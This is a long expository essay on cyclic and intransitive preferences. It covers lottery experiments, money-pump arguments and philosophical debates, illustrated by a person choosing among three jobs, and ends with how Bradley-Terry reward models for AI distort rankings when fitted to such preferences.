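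If a person answers the same question twice and makes a mistake with probability e each time, her two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A person who contradicts herself in 18 per cent of repeated questions therefore has an error rate of 10 per cent. The model estimates a separate error rate for each question because some comparisons are harder than others.

Three options make three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, of which six are transitive rankings and two are cycles. Asking about every pair twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers, and the model uses their frequencies to estimate the three error rates and how often the person really has each pattern. Someone who switches between rankings will tend to give one ranking twice in one session and a different ranking twice in another, while someone with a settled cycle will tend to give the cycle twice. If a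 person ranks the options ABC and makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, she has a less than 1 per cent chance of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A both times, because she would have to make the same mistake about A and C twice.

Birnbaum used this method with gambles that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed to produce cycles. A marble drawn from an urn determines the prize, and the three colours are equally likely. One of the four sets of gambles was:

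| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

With gambles like the three used earlier to illustrate regret theory, someone who always takes the gamble more likely to pay more will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. In 2018, Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people choices like these, but each person made each choice only twice. Birnbaum reanalysed their data with a true-and-error model and estimated that 11 per cent of the preference patterns cycled in this direction and 18 per cent in the opposite direction. Group data can't show whether many people have cyclic preferences occasionally or a few have them consistently.

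In the new experiment, 24 students made every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. Birnbaum excluded two who seemed to be answering at random. Of the remaining 22, seven had significantly intransitive preferences at least some of the time. Three had the cycle that comes from choosing the option more likely to win, an estimated 34 to 95 per cent of the time. The other four had the opposite cycle, which regret could explain, an estimated 8 to 33 per cent of the time.

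Only one student kept to the same cycle almost throughout the experiment. Another mostly ranked the gambles in the first two sets Y, X, Z in the early sessions, but always chose in a cycle in the last eight. Across all sessions, this student chose X over Y 45 per cent of the time in the first set, Y over Z every time, and Z over X 33 per cent of the time. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Of the seven students with intransitive preferences, three satisfied every triangle inequality.

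The experiment also casts doubt on Regenwetter and colleagues' tests, which assume that each choice is independent of the others. For 21 of the 22 students, answers from sessions close together agreed more than answers from sessions far apart. Preferences seem to change gradually instead of being drawn anew for each choice. Birnbaum found evidence of such changes in 14 students, twice as many as had intransitive preferences.

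There are reasons for caution about the seven. The students completed all 30 sessions within two hours, so some may have settled on a shortcut they wouldn't use for a one-time choice. The student who switched to a cycle after about 20 sessions may have done this. The true-and-error model fitted badly for three students, including this one, whose switch is nevertheless obvious from the raw answers. For most of the seven, the most common pattern was still a transitive ranking.

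### Predicting who will choose in circles

If cycles were only random slips, a person's cycles in one set of choices would not help predict her cycles in another. Ranyard and colleagues tested this when they analyzed Tversky's experiment and four later ones with similar lotteries. Tversky and Henry Montgomery had selected their participants using a preliminary test. For two other experiments, Ranyard and colleagues used additional choices by the same participants to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity in the main set. They predicted violations by participants who took the bigger prize when the lotteries were close and the better chance when the lotteries were far apart, or the reverse.

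The Bayesian analysis strongly supported a model with such violations for 20 of the 29 people the researchers had picked out. In the two experiments that also tested people they hadn't picked out, it did so for 5 of the 31 such people. The prediction was least accurate in the Illinois experiment, where it held for two of the six students.

Across all five experiments, the choices of 41 of 116 people (35 per cent) strongly supported an intransitive model. The 116 include 26 people whom Tversky and Montgomery screened out and never tested fully. Without them, the share is 46 per cent, but that is too high for people in general, because Tversky and Montgomery selected the remaining people in those two experiments for their circular choices.

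The evidence is also stronger for some of the 41 than for others. For 15 of them, the best model violated weak stochastic transitivity but satisfied the triangle inequality, so a mixture of rankings could still explain their choices. If that mixture were stable, it would also make a person's violations predictable. For the other 26, the best model violated both conditions. These 26 included 11 of the 30 people in an experiment by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues, but none of the 18 Illinois students. It is unclear why such similar lotteries gave such different results.

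Ranyard and colleagues did not compare these models with a fixed ranking model that has unequal error rates, though such a model can also violate the triangle inequality. They suggest studying models with error parameters in later work.

### Using the speed of a choice

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, a working paper, try to settle the argument by looking at how long people take to choose. Their method relies on two regularities that psychologists have observed in many kinds of task:

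- People choose more consistently when they have a strong preference than when they are close to indifferent.
- They also choose faster when they have a strong preference.

Together, these imply that mistakes tend to be slow. If most cycles came from mistakes, they should usually include at least one slow choice.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this on two existing data sets. In the first, collected by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries, some with a four-second limit and some without. In the second, from Kalenscher's experiment, 30 people in a brain scanner compared five lotteries much like Tversky's, making each choice 20 times. The researchers called a person's choice between two lotteries fast if her average time for it was below her median time for all choices. On average, 54 per cent of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the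 first data set involved only fast choices. In the second, 90 per cent did.

This comparison is rough because the line between fast and slow is arbitrary. The main method doesn't use one. It describes a person by a function v(x,y), the strength of her preference for x over y. Each time she chooses, random noise that averages zero is added to v(x,y). She picks x if the sum is positive and y if it is negative, and the further the sum is from zero, the faster she chooses.

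Let F(x,y)(t) be the share of her choices of x over y that take her no longer than time t. The method concludes that v(x,y) is at least zero if, for every t,

p(x,y) F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) F(y,x)(t)

By every deadline, she has chosen x at least as often as y. If she has chosen x more often by at least one deadline, v(x,y) is positive, and she strictly prefers x.

The reason is that choices made within a deadline are those in which her momentary preference was stronger than some level. The condition therefore means that momentary preferences stronger than any given level favour x at least as often as y. Her average preference is v(x,y), because the noise averages zero, so v(x,y) can't favour y.

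The job example shows why choice frequencies alone don't establish a preference. Suppose the woman again uses one criterion at random each time, and the strength of her momentary preference is the gap between the jobs' scores on that criterion. Between A and B, she favours A by one point when she thinks about pay or free time, and B by two points when she thinks about interest. She chooses A two times in three, but her fastest choices are all for B. The condition fails, so under this method her choices don't establish that she prefers A. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the method doesn't identify a cycle.

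Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a cycle a revealed transitivity violation if every preference in it passes the test. One participant in Kalenscher's experiment chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 in 65 per cent of trials. The same person chose the $425 lottery over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 90 per cent of trials, and the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60 per cent. All three preferences passed. Another participant's cycle had frequencies of 55, 80 and 60 per cent, but one preference failed, so the researchers classed the cycle as inconclusive.

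The method gave a verdict on every pair in only some of the possible cycles, and the shares below are averages across participants.

| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles with a verdict on every pair | 21% | 54% |
| Revealed violations, as a share of these | 19% | 14% |
| Revealed violations, as a share of all violations of weak stochastic transitivity | 19% | 40% |

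Everyone in the first data set had at least one revealed violation. In the second, some people had none, and others had violations in half of the cycles that had a verdict. Time limits made no significant difference, and people did not have significantly more violations in the second half of a session, as they might if they were tiring.

In the most common cycles, people made a series of small trades but rejected their combined result. For example, they repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance, but then gave up a much better chance for a much bigger prize. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one Tversky predicted. In the models that Ranyard and colleagues fitted to Kalenscher's data, all the violations ran in Tversky's direction, so the two analyses may not be detecting the same behaviour.

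Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe their evidence as conclusive, but their method allows for a mixture of rankings only if a stronger momentary preference always leads to a faster choice. Suppose the woman picks a criterion at random but takes equally long over every choice. Within any deadline, she would choose A over B twice as often as B over A, and likewise for B over C and C over A. Researchers using the method would then conclude that her preferences are cyclic, although each choice came from a transitive ranking.

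Small samples are another weakness. The mathematical result applies to true choice frequencies and response times, but the researchers had to estimate these, using about 20 choices per pair in Kalenscher's experiment. They checked whether the estimates met the condition but did not allow for chance. The participant who chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60 per cent of trials did so about 12 times out of 20. Someone deciding by coin toss would choose it at least that often about a quarter of the time. With many possible cycles to check for each person, some of the revealed violations could be due to chance.

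### Why few cycles don't prove a utility function

Most people's choices in these experiments were transitive most of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, show that people could choose almost as consistently without a utility function. Mostly transitive choices therefore do not establish that people have a utility function and occasionally make mistakes.

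Someone might compare two uncertain options by drawing one sample from each and choosing the option with the better sample. For example, she might compare two restaurants by recalling one meal at each. If she draws new samples for every comparison, she has no fixed preference between the restaurants. Yet with three options, the chance that her choices form a cycle is never more than 8/27, or about 30 per cent.

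The following options reach this limit. A is worth 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise. B is worth 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. C is always worth 2. A beats B with probability 5/9, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. The chance of a cycle in this direction is 5/9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 20/81, and the chance of the reverse cycle is 4/9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/81. The total chance of a cycle is therefore 24/81, or 8/27.

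Drawing a ranking at random for each comparison can produce slightly more cycles, up to one time in three. The woman who thinks about a random criterion reaches this limit. Each step of the cycle has probability 2/3, so the whole cycle has probability 8/27 and the reverse cycle 1/27, which add up to 1/3. Even then, if a system asks her about each pair once, her answers will look like an ordinary ranking two times in three.

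Cycles are even rarer when the person remembers some of her samples. Suppose she samples A and B, remembers B's sample when she compares B with C, and remembers C's when she compares C with A, but has to sample A again. The chance of a cycle is then at most 1/4, and it is 1/12 if all three options have the same continuous distribution of values. Rubinstein and Segal conclude that a small number of cycles is weak evidence for fixed transitive preferences.

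The limits apply to three options. If all the options have the same distribution of values and this kind of chooser samples afresh each time, the probability that her choices contain a cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

Counting cycles can also exaggerate how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person choosing among 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, who prefers the higher number in every pair but one. Her preferences contain one cycle of three options if she prefers 0 to 2, but 100 such cycles if she instead prefers 0 to 101.

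### Beyond lotteries

Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable violations of transitivity, and he chose lotteries and participants for that purpose. He wrote that his experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general. Most later researchers have used his lotteries or others designed to produce cycles. Their results are evidence that some people can have intransitive preferences, but can't show how common such preferences are in everyday decisions.

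Researchers have looked for cycles in other kinds of choice, with mixed results. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Li and Loomes found many intransitive choices between sums of money paid at different times. Others have found them in choices between sound systems, flights and software packages. The evidence is weaker for hypothetical medical treatments and for choices between potential sexual partners. Neither age nor alcohol seems to have much effect on how often people violate transitivity in choices between gambles.

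The woman's choice between three jobs differs from the lottery experiments in ways that could make cycles more or less likely. She has three criteria, while a lottery with a single prize has only two. One of her criteria, interest, is hard to put a number on, so she may find it harder to give each job an overall score. But she has much more at stake than a few dollars, and she can think for days instead of seconds. She also chooses only once, so nobody could estimate her error rate by asking her 60 times.

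People who compare AI outputs for a reward model make many choices, often quickly and for small payments, as the participants in these experiments did. But the outputs are long texts with many qualities, and nobody has chosen them so that small differences add up to a large one. None of the experiments described here used such material. To find out how often one annotator's preferences form a cycle, researchers would need to show the same person every pair from a set of three or more responses, and repeat each comparison often enough to distinguish cycles from mistakes and changes of mind.

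## Whether a preference cycle is a mistake

Suppose the woman with three job offers prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A every time anyone asks, so careless answers can't explain the cycle. She could still be making a mistake, if she would agree to drop one of the preferences on seeing all three together. A system trying to learn what she wants could then look for the utility function that fits her corrected preferences. But if all three preferences are reasonable, there may be no such function, and any ranking the system attributed to her would misrepresent her.

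### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that other people can exploit anyone who has them. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagined a Mr S. who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to him than the difference in rank. His department head notices this and charges him $25 each time he swaps his post for one he prefers. Because he prefers another post to whichever one he holds, he always has another swap to pay for.

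The woman could lose money in the same way. Suppose she has job A and a recruiter charges £20 per swap. She pays to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. She is then back in job A, £60 poorer, and would still pay to swap A for C.

If she knows about the three offers in advance, however, she can protect herself. She can see that if she ever held B, she would pay to go back to A. Exchanging C for B would therefore leave her with A after paying three fees, and she would rather keep C. So she makes only one swap, and pays £20 for a job she prefers to the one she had. This reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, is called backward induction. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that it defeats the standard pump, and that losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

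Philosophers later found a pump that works on people who use backward induction. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that this pump relies on the implausible assumption that the woman would go on choosing rationally, and trust herself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson describes the Upfront Money Pump, which avoids this assumption.

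In this version, the recruiter tells the woman, who holds A, that he will make up to three offers and will leave as soon as she accepts one. He will first offer to leave for £20. If she refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that, C in exchange for A. Both exchanges are free. The table works backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
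|---|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | C | A | Accepts |
| B in exchange for A | B | C, since she would accept it | Accepts |
| Leave her with A for £20 | A minus £20 | B, since she would accept it | Accepts |

She pays £20 to keep a job that she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

The weaker assumption is enough because the argument doesn't depend on what she would do after an irrational choice. Suppose she could reach the offer of C without having chosen irrationally. She would then accept C, and she would have known this when she turned down B. But she prefers B to C, so turning down B was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. If she refuses to pay the £20, she will therefore end up with B, and she prefers A minus £20 to B.

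### The premises

Gustafsson lists what the argument needs. Applied to the woman, the premises are:

1. If she strictly prefers one job to another, she does so by some margin, so there is a fee small enough that she would still pay it.
2. What it is rational for her to choose at any point depends only on the outcomes she can still reach.
3. She uses backward induction, at least as long as she has made no irrational choice.
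4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free.
5. Someone could make her this series of offers.
6. If a set of preferences would force a person to be irrational in some possible situation, it is irrational in every situation.

The last premise answers the complaint that real recruiters don't behave like this. Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational can't depend on whether she happens to meet an exploiter. But the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences do harm in practice, and a person might have them all her life without losing money because of them. We therefore can't assume that experience will have taught people to get rid of them.

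### Refusing, planning and redescribing

The first premise rules out her refusing to pay for anything. That premise seems reasonable for jobs, since it would be strange to firmly prefer A to B but be unwilling to pay even a penny for it. She might instead refuse only the £20 deal, because she would never pick "A minus £20" if she could choose directly among all the outcomes. But she knows that refusing will leave her with B, which she likes less.

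A more promising defence is to decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then keep to that decision. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, agrees that nobody can exploit a person who does this, but argues that rationality doesn't require it, because rationality applies to each action separately. He also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

Gustafsson argues that keeping to the plan would itself be irrational. When the recruiter offers C, the woman prefers it to A, all things considered, so by refusing she takes the job she likes less. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she now prefers A to C, she has escaped the pump by giving up her cycle, which suggests that the cycle was at fault. She might instead care about sticking to her plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson considers this irrational too, since her reasons for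 making the plan no longer apply. This reply is the least convincing, because many people do value keeping their resolutions. Gustafsson acknowledges that ruling out such preferences goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality.

Some apparent cycles disappear when we describe the options more fully. A man might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He has the last preference because he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home to avoid the mountains. If we count staying at home as two options, one cowardly and one not, his preferences over the four options are transitive. Davidson and colleagues similarly deal with changes over time by treating an option today and the same option later as different alternatives.

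Without a limit, this method would explain away every cycle, because we could always distinguish "A when the alternative is B" from "A when the alternative is C". Transitivity would then rule out nothing. Gustafsson therefore distinguishes two outcomes only if a person could rationally care about the difference. A person could rationally care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that a different alternative was available. Deciding which differences count requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, so the money-pump argument can't rest on formal conditions alone.

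If the woman would feel guilty about taking A when she could have had C and its free time, she may still have a utility function, but one defined over jobs together with the offers she turned down. If a value-learning system recorded only which job she took, her preferences would appear cyclic.

### Different reasons for different pairs

Some authors think cyclic preferences can be reasonable without any redescription. In *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, Nurmi compares three universities by publications, teaching and external impact. The rankings match those in the job table, and weighting the criteria equally produces a cycle. Nurmi argues that the grounds for preferring A to B may differ from the grounds for preferring B to C, and that nothing guarantees the grounds for comparing A with C will make the three preferences transitive. He accepts that transitivity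 is plausible in some cases, such as preferences between sums of money.

If a friend questioned any one of the woman's preferences, she could give two good reasons for it and admit one against it.

Davidson and colleagues grant that the reasons for each comparison may be good, but deny that those reasons could ever justify the whole set of preferences. Preferences are supposed to guide choice, and Davidson and colleagues define a rational choice as one where the person prefers no other available option. If the woman has to choose from all three jobs, she will prefer another job to whichever one she picks, so none of her choices is rational by this definition. The argument doesn't depend on a recruiter or a series of trades, so she can't avoid the problem through foresight or careful planning.

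In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi agrees that someone with a cycle will prefer another option to whichever one she chooses. But he thinks reasonable choices don't have to maximise anything, and in the longer article he describes other ways to choose. One is to eliminate an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. In the job cycle, A beats B but doesn't beat C, which B beats, so A doesn't eliminate B. The same reasoning applies to the other two jobs, so the rule allows her to take any of the three.

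Her reasons would then settle the choice between any two of the jobs, but not the choice among all three. That may be uncomfortable, but it isn't obviously irrational, since people often have to choose when their reasons don't single out one option. A utility function that ranked the three jobs would add an ordering that her reasons don't supply.

### Cycles in what is better

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that "better than" itself is not transitive. If they are right, someone who always preferred the better outcome could have cyclic preferences without making any mistake.

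In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) describes one of Rachels's examples. Outcome A is a year of excruciating agony. B is two years of slightly less intense pain, and each later outcome again doubles the duration and slightly reduces the intensity. The last outcome, Z, is more than 33 million years of mild pain, like that of a hangnail. Many people judge A better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Z, because a slight reduction in pain doesn't seem worth twice the duration. Yet they also judge Z better than A.

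Philosophers have replied in several ways:

- Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve, as *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox* reports, argue that the general premises don't entail a cycle, and compare the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If each reduction in pain is smaller than the last, the series may never get from agony to mild discomfort. This doesn't affect an example like Rachels's, which gets there in 25 steps.
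- John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives such as "better" and "taller". Temkin answers that even if one sense of "better than" is transitive, another important sense need not be.
- Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that at least some of these examples arise from vagueness, as in the puzzle about how many grains make a heap.
- Hájek and Rabinowicz discuss similar sequences of populations and suggest that some members are only "almost better" than the one just before them. "Almost better" can run in a circle, as majority preference can.

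Nebel's own argument doesn't assume transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to every outcome in the series and supposes that this makes A neutral overall. The outcomes still seem to get worse at each step, and by D they are clearly bad. Anything worse than something bad must be bad, so every outcome from D to Z is bad. But A still seems worse than Z, so A must be bad too, which contradicts the supposition that it is neutral. Nebel concludes that we should reject at least one of the comparisons in the cycle, and tentatively suggests that the problem is a form of the heap puzzle.

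This is a strong reply about value, but it applies less directly to preference, because the woman can prefer A to B without thinking that any of the jobs is good or bad overall. Vagueness also explains her cycle less well than it explains the choices of Tversky's car buyer, who accepts one small extra after another and can easily misjudge each step. Her three jobs differ plainly on every criterion.

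### What people do when they see the conflict

Another approach is to ask people whether they consider their own cycles mistakes. After his lottery experiment, Tversky explained transitivity to his participants. They said they hadn't paid special attention to it but were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. Most of them had made choices that suggested otherwise. Their answers show that they expected to be consistent, but not how they would have responded to a cycle of their own.

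Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first showed participants several rules for choosing between lotteries, which were represented by coloured circles, and asked whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. Under the transitivity rule, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get A over C. Participants who declined a rule would choose for themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their payment, so they had a reason to select only rules they agreed with. Eighty-three per cent wanted the transitivity rule, and only 11 per cent wanted its opposite, which would give them C over A, so few were simply agreeing to whatever the researchers offered.

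The participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Of those who had selected the transitivity rule, 43 per cent broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between the rule and their choices, in neutral language, and let them change either, both or neither. The table compares their responses with those of people who had selected the opposite rule and then broken it.

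| Response | Transitivity (41 conflicts) | Opposite rule (22 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their lottery choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Gave up the rule | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 17% | 23% |
| Made other changes | 12% | 27% |

Most people who endorsed transitivity therefore treated their lottery choices as the mistake. However, only people who had already endorsed the rule saw these conflicts, and the researchers counted random errors as mistakes too. Someone with an ordinary ranking who clicked on the wrong lottery would be glad to correct it. The 66 per cent probably includes many such slips, so we can't infer from it how often people give up a settled cycle.

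Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, allowing for the fact that one person's answers are not independent. They found that people were reliably more willing to revise their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules studied. These were transitivity and the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. They confirmed the result for the second rule with 451 new participants but didn't retest transitivity, so the evidence for transitivity still consists of 41 conflicts.

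Other evidence is scarce. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose, and notes that all of them involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". But people don't accept every rule that researchers recommend. Bayle and colleagues point out that many still violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory after reading arguments for it.

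### Three ways to break a cycle

Even if the woman agrees that her cycle is a mistake, she still has to decide which preference to change. Reversing any one of the three gives a transitive ranking, and each reversal gives a different ranking.

| Preference she gives up | Preference she adopts | New ranking | Criterion with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A over C | ABC | Pay |
| A over B | B over A | BCA | Interest |
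| B over C | C over B | CAB | Free time |

Each preference in the cycle had two criteria in its favour and one against. Reversing one of these preferences makes her overall ranking the same as her ranking by the criterion that was against it, so the three possible new rankings are her original rankings by pay, interest and free time. Becoming indifferent between A and C wouldn't be enough, because her preferences would remain intransitive if she still preferred A to B and B to C.

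We might look for the ranking that changes the fewest of her preferences. Nurmi discusses this method, known as Slater's rule, and warns that several rankings may tie. That happens here, since ABC, BCA and CAB each require one change, while the other three strict rankings require two. The cycle alone gives no reason to choose among the three tied rankings.

Knowing how strong each preference is could break the tie. With the weights used earlier (40 per cent for pay, 35 for interest and 25 for free time), C beats A by the narrowest margin. If she gave up that preference, she would rank A first, B second and C third.

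She may have held this ranking all along, or she may have created it by reflecting. The statistician Leonard Savage took the first view of one of his own preferences, which he had reversed, writing that "I have corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck also treat revised choices as closer to what people want to express, because people make them with more information. But they allow that people may just like their choices to follow logical principles. Such a person could adopt any of the three rankings to be consistent, without having held it before.

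A researcher could look for evidence by having the woman resolve the cycle on several occasions, with the pairs in a different order each time. If she always gave up the same preference, regardless of the order or the criterion someone had just mentioned, this would suggest that she had a stable ranking and had failed to follow it in her earlier choices. If she settled on ABC after talking about her mortgage and CAB after talking about her children, the conversations would have helped to create the ranking. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to compare original and revised choices in this much detail.

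A ranking that she creates by reflecting can still be worth learning. If she endorses it and keeps to it, a utility function would represent her preferences among the jobs from then on. But the function wouldn't explain her earlier choices, and a system that asked her to resolve the conflict might have led her to a different ranking if it had asked about another pair first.

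## What happens when one reward function is fitted to conflicted preferences

Most systems record a person's choices and fit one score to each option, without giving her a chance to resolve conflicts between her preferences. This procedure always returns scores, even when no scores could reproduce her choices, and the resulting ranking can depend on which questions she answered.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

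Suppose a system asks the woman to choose between each pair of jobs 90 times. She chooses A over B 60 times, B over C 60 times, and C over A 60 times, as she might if she judged by one randomly chosen criterion each time. The system then fits the Bradley-Terry model to these choices.

Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3. No single reward function r can reproduce these probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model, which requires the gap r(x) − r(y) to equal ln(p/(1 − p)) when the person chooses x over y with probability p. A probability of 2/3 requires a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. These gaps would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once.

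The system instead looks for the scores that make her recorded choices most probable. At those scores, the model predicts the same total number of wins for each job as the job actually had. Each job won 60 comparisons against one rival and 30 against the other, for a total of 90. If all three scores are equal, the model predicts 45 wins against each rival, also a total of 90. Only equal scores match these totals, so the fitted model gives every choice a probability of one half.

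The scores can't distinguish a firm cycle of preferences from indifference. Someone who always chose A over B, B over C, and C over A would get these same scores, because each job would again win 90 comparisons. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also get them, apart from chance variation.

If the system never asks about A and C, the scores can match all the data. A scores 0.69 more than B, and B scores 0.69 more than C, so A scores 1.39 more than C. The model then predicts that she would choose A over C with probability 0.8, although she actually does so one time in three. Leaving out a different pair gives a different ranking:

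| Pair the system never asks about | Fitted ranking | Prediction for that pair | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | ABC | A over C, 0.8 | A over C, 0.33 |
| A and B | BCA | B over A, 0.8 | B over A, 0.33 |
| B and C | CAB | C over B, 0.8 | C over B, 0.33 |

These are her rankings by pay, interest and free time. A developer might conclude that she cares mainly about pay, when the model produced that ranking only because the system never compared A with C. The scores fit the recorded choices perfectly in all three cases, so the data would not reveal the mistake. If she followed the cycle every time, the error would be even larger, because the model would predict A over C with near certainty when she would always choose C.

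A system might also ask about every pair, but about some more often than others. In the next table, her choice frequencies stay the same, and only the number of questions about A and C changes.

| Questions about A and C, compared with each other pair | Fitted ranking | Predicted chance of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| None | ABC | 0.80 |
| A tenth as many | ABC | 0.74 |
| Half as many | ABC | 0.58 |
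| Equally many | All tied | 0.50 |
| Twice as many | CBA | 0.43 |

The ranking in the last row gets two of her three usual choices backwards. It puts B above A and C above B, although she chooses A over B and B over C two times in three. The extra questions add enough wins for C and losses for A to outweigh A's wins over B and C's losses to B.

### When a reward model exists

The Bradley-Terry model has to match how often she makes each choice, not just which option she usually prefers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard, under which a reward model captures a set of preferences if it scores x higher than y whenever more than half the choices between them favour x. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter, and neither does the formula that links scores to choices.

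They prove that even by this standard, a reward model exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle, assuming that no pair splits exactly evenly. Without cycles or ties, the majority preferences are complete and transitive, so they have a utility function, which can serve as the reward model.

To find out whether preferences contain a cycle, it is enough to check the options three at a time. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, these three form a cycle. If A beats C, we can leave out B, and the remaining options still form a cycle. Repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of three.

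Liu and colleagues also estimate how likely cycles are when several people label responses from a language model. They assume that each labeler has a strict ranking of all n responses and draws it independently at random. If all rankings are equally likely and there are at least three labelers, the probability that majority preferences contain a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of responses grows, the probability approaches 1 exponentially fast. The same kind of bound holds for the Luce model, in which each response has a weight λ and a labeler builds a ranking from the top down, choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights must stay within fixed limits, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

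Cycles are much rarer with only three responses. In a simulation, about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produced a cycle.

The theorem about when a reward model exists applies unchanged to one person, because its proof uses only the share of choices that favour each option, whether they come from a thousand people or from one woman on a thousand occasions. The theorem therefore rules out a reward model for the woman whose choices form a cycle, with each option chosen over the next two times in three, even if she had a transitive ranking in mind each time.

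The probability result is harder to apply to one person. Liu and colleagues assume that no individual has cyclic preferences, so all their cycles come from disagreement between people. They remark that an individual's cyclic preferences would make it impossible to align a model even with that one person. We could treat the woman's criteria as the labelers. If she had at least three criteria that ranked the jobs independently at random, and she followed May's rule, a long enough list of jobs would almost certainly contain a cycle. But she may not follow May's rule, and criteria are often related. Better-paid jobs, for example, may leave less free time.

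The result also depends on having a limited number of labelers. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen labeler ranks one response above another with probability λ/(λ + λ′), where λ and λ′ are the weights of the two responses. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores of ln λ and ln λ′. An unlimited number of labelers would therefore show no cycle, and a reward model would describe their combined preferences perfectly. The same is true of a person who draws a new ranking from the Luce model for every choice. So a reward model can sometimes describe a person who switches between rankings, depending on which rankings she uses and how often.

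### Giving the model more information

Describing the options in more detail may not solve the problem. Reward models for language models usually work in two steps. The first turns a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the second calculates a score from the embedding. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same score.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) examine what happens when the embedding becomes more detailed. In their first example, as in the woman's choices, each of three responses is chosen over one of the others two-thirds of the time. The responses differ in two yes-or-no features. For the jobs, these might be a city location and a pension, with A and C in the city and B and C offering pensions.

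If the embedding records only the location, A and C get the same score, so the model must predict that she chooses A over C half the time, although she does so only a third of the time. If the embedding records both features, all three jobs can have different scores, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle in her choices.

Dong and colleagues measure the fit by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. The lowest possible loss comes from predicting every choice with its true probability. They prove that any loss above this minimum is the sum of two parts:

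- The embedding loss comes from giving the same description to options that people treat differently.
- The agreement cost comes from choices that no single set of scores can match, even after the embedding has merged some of the options.

For the woman's choices, the lowest possible loss is about 0.637 per comparison. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693, about 0.057 above that minimum. These are the best available scores with either embedding, so adding the second feature doesn't improve the fit. The excess is all embedding loss when the embedding records only the location, and all agreement cost when it records both features.

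More detailed embeddings reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by revealing more cycles. If all three preferences in a cycle exceed one half by some margin, that triple adds an amount to the agreement cost that no scores within the theorem's limits can remove. The same trade-off applies to direct preference optimisation. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embeddings grew. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size.

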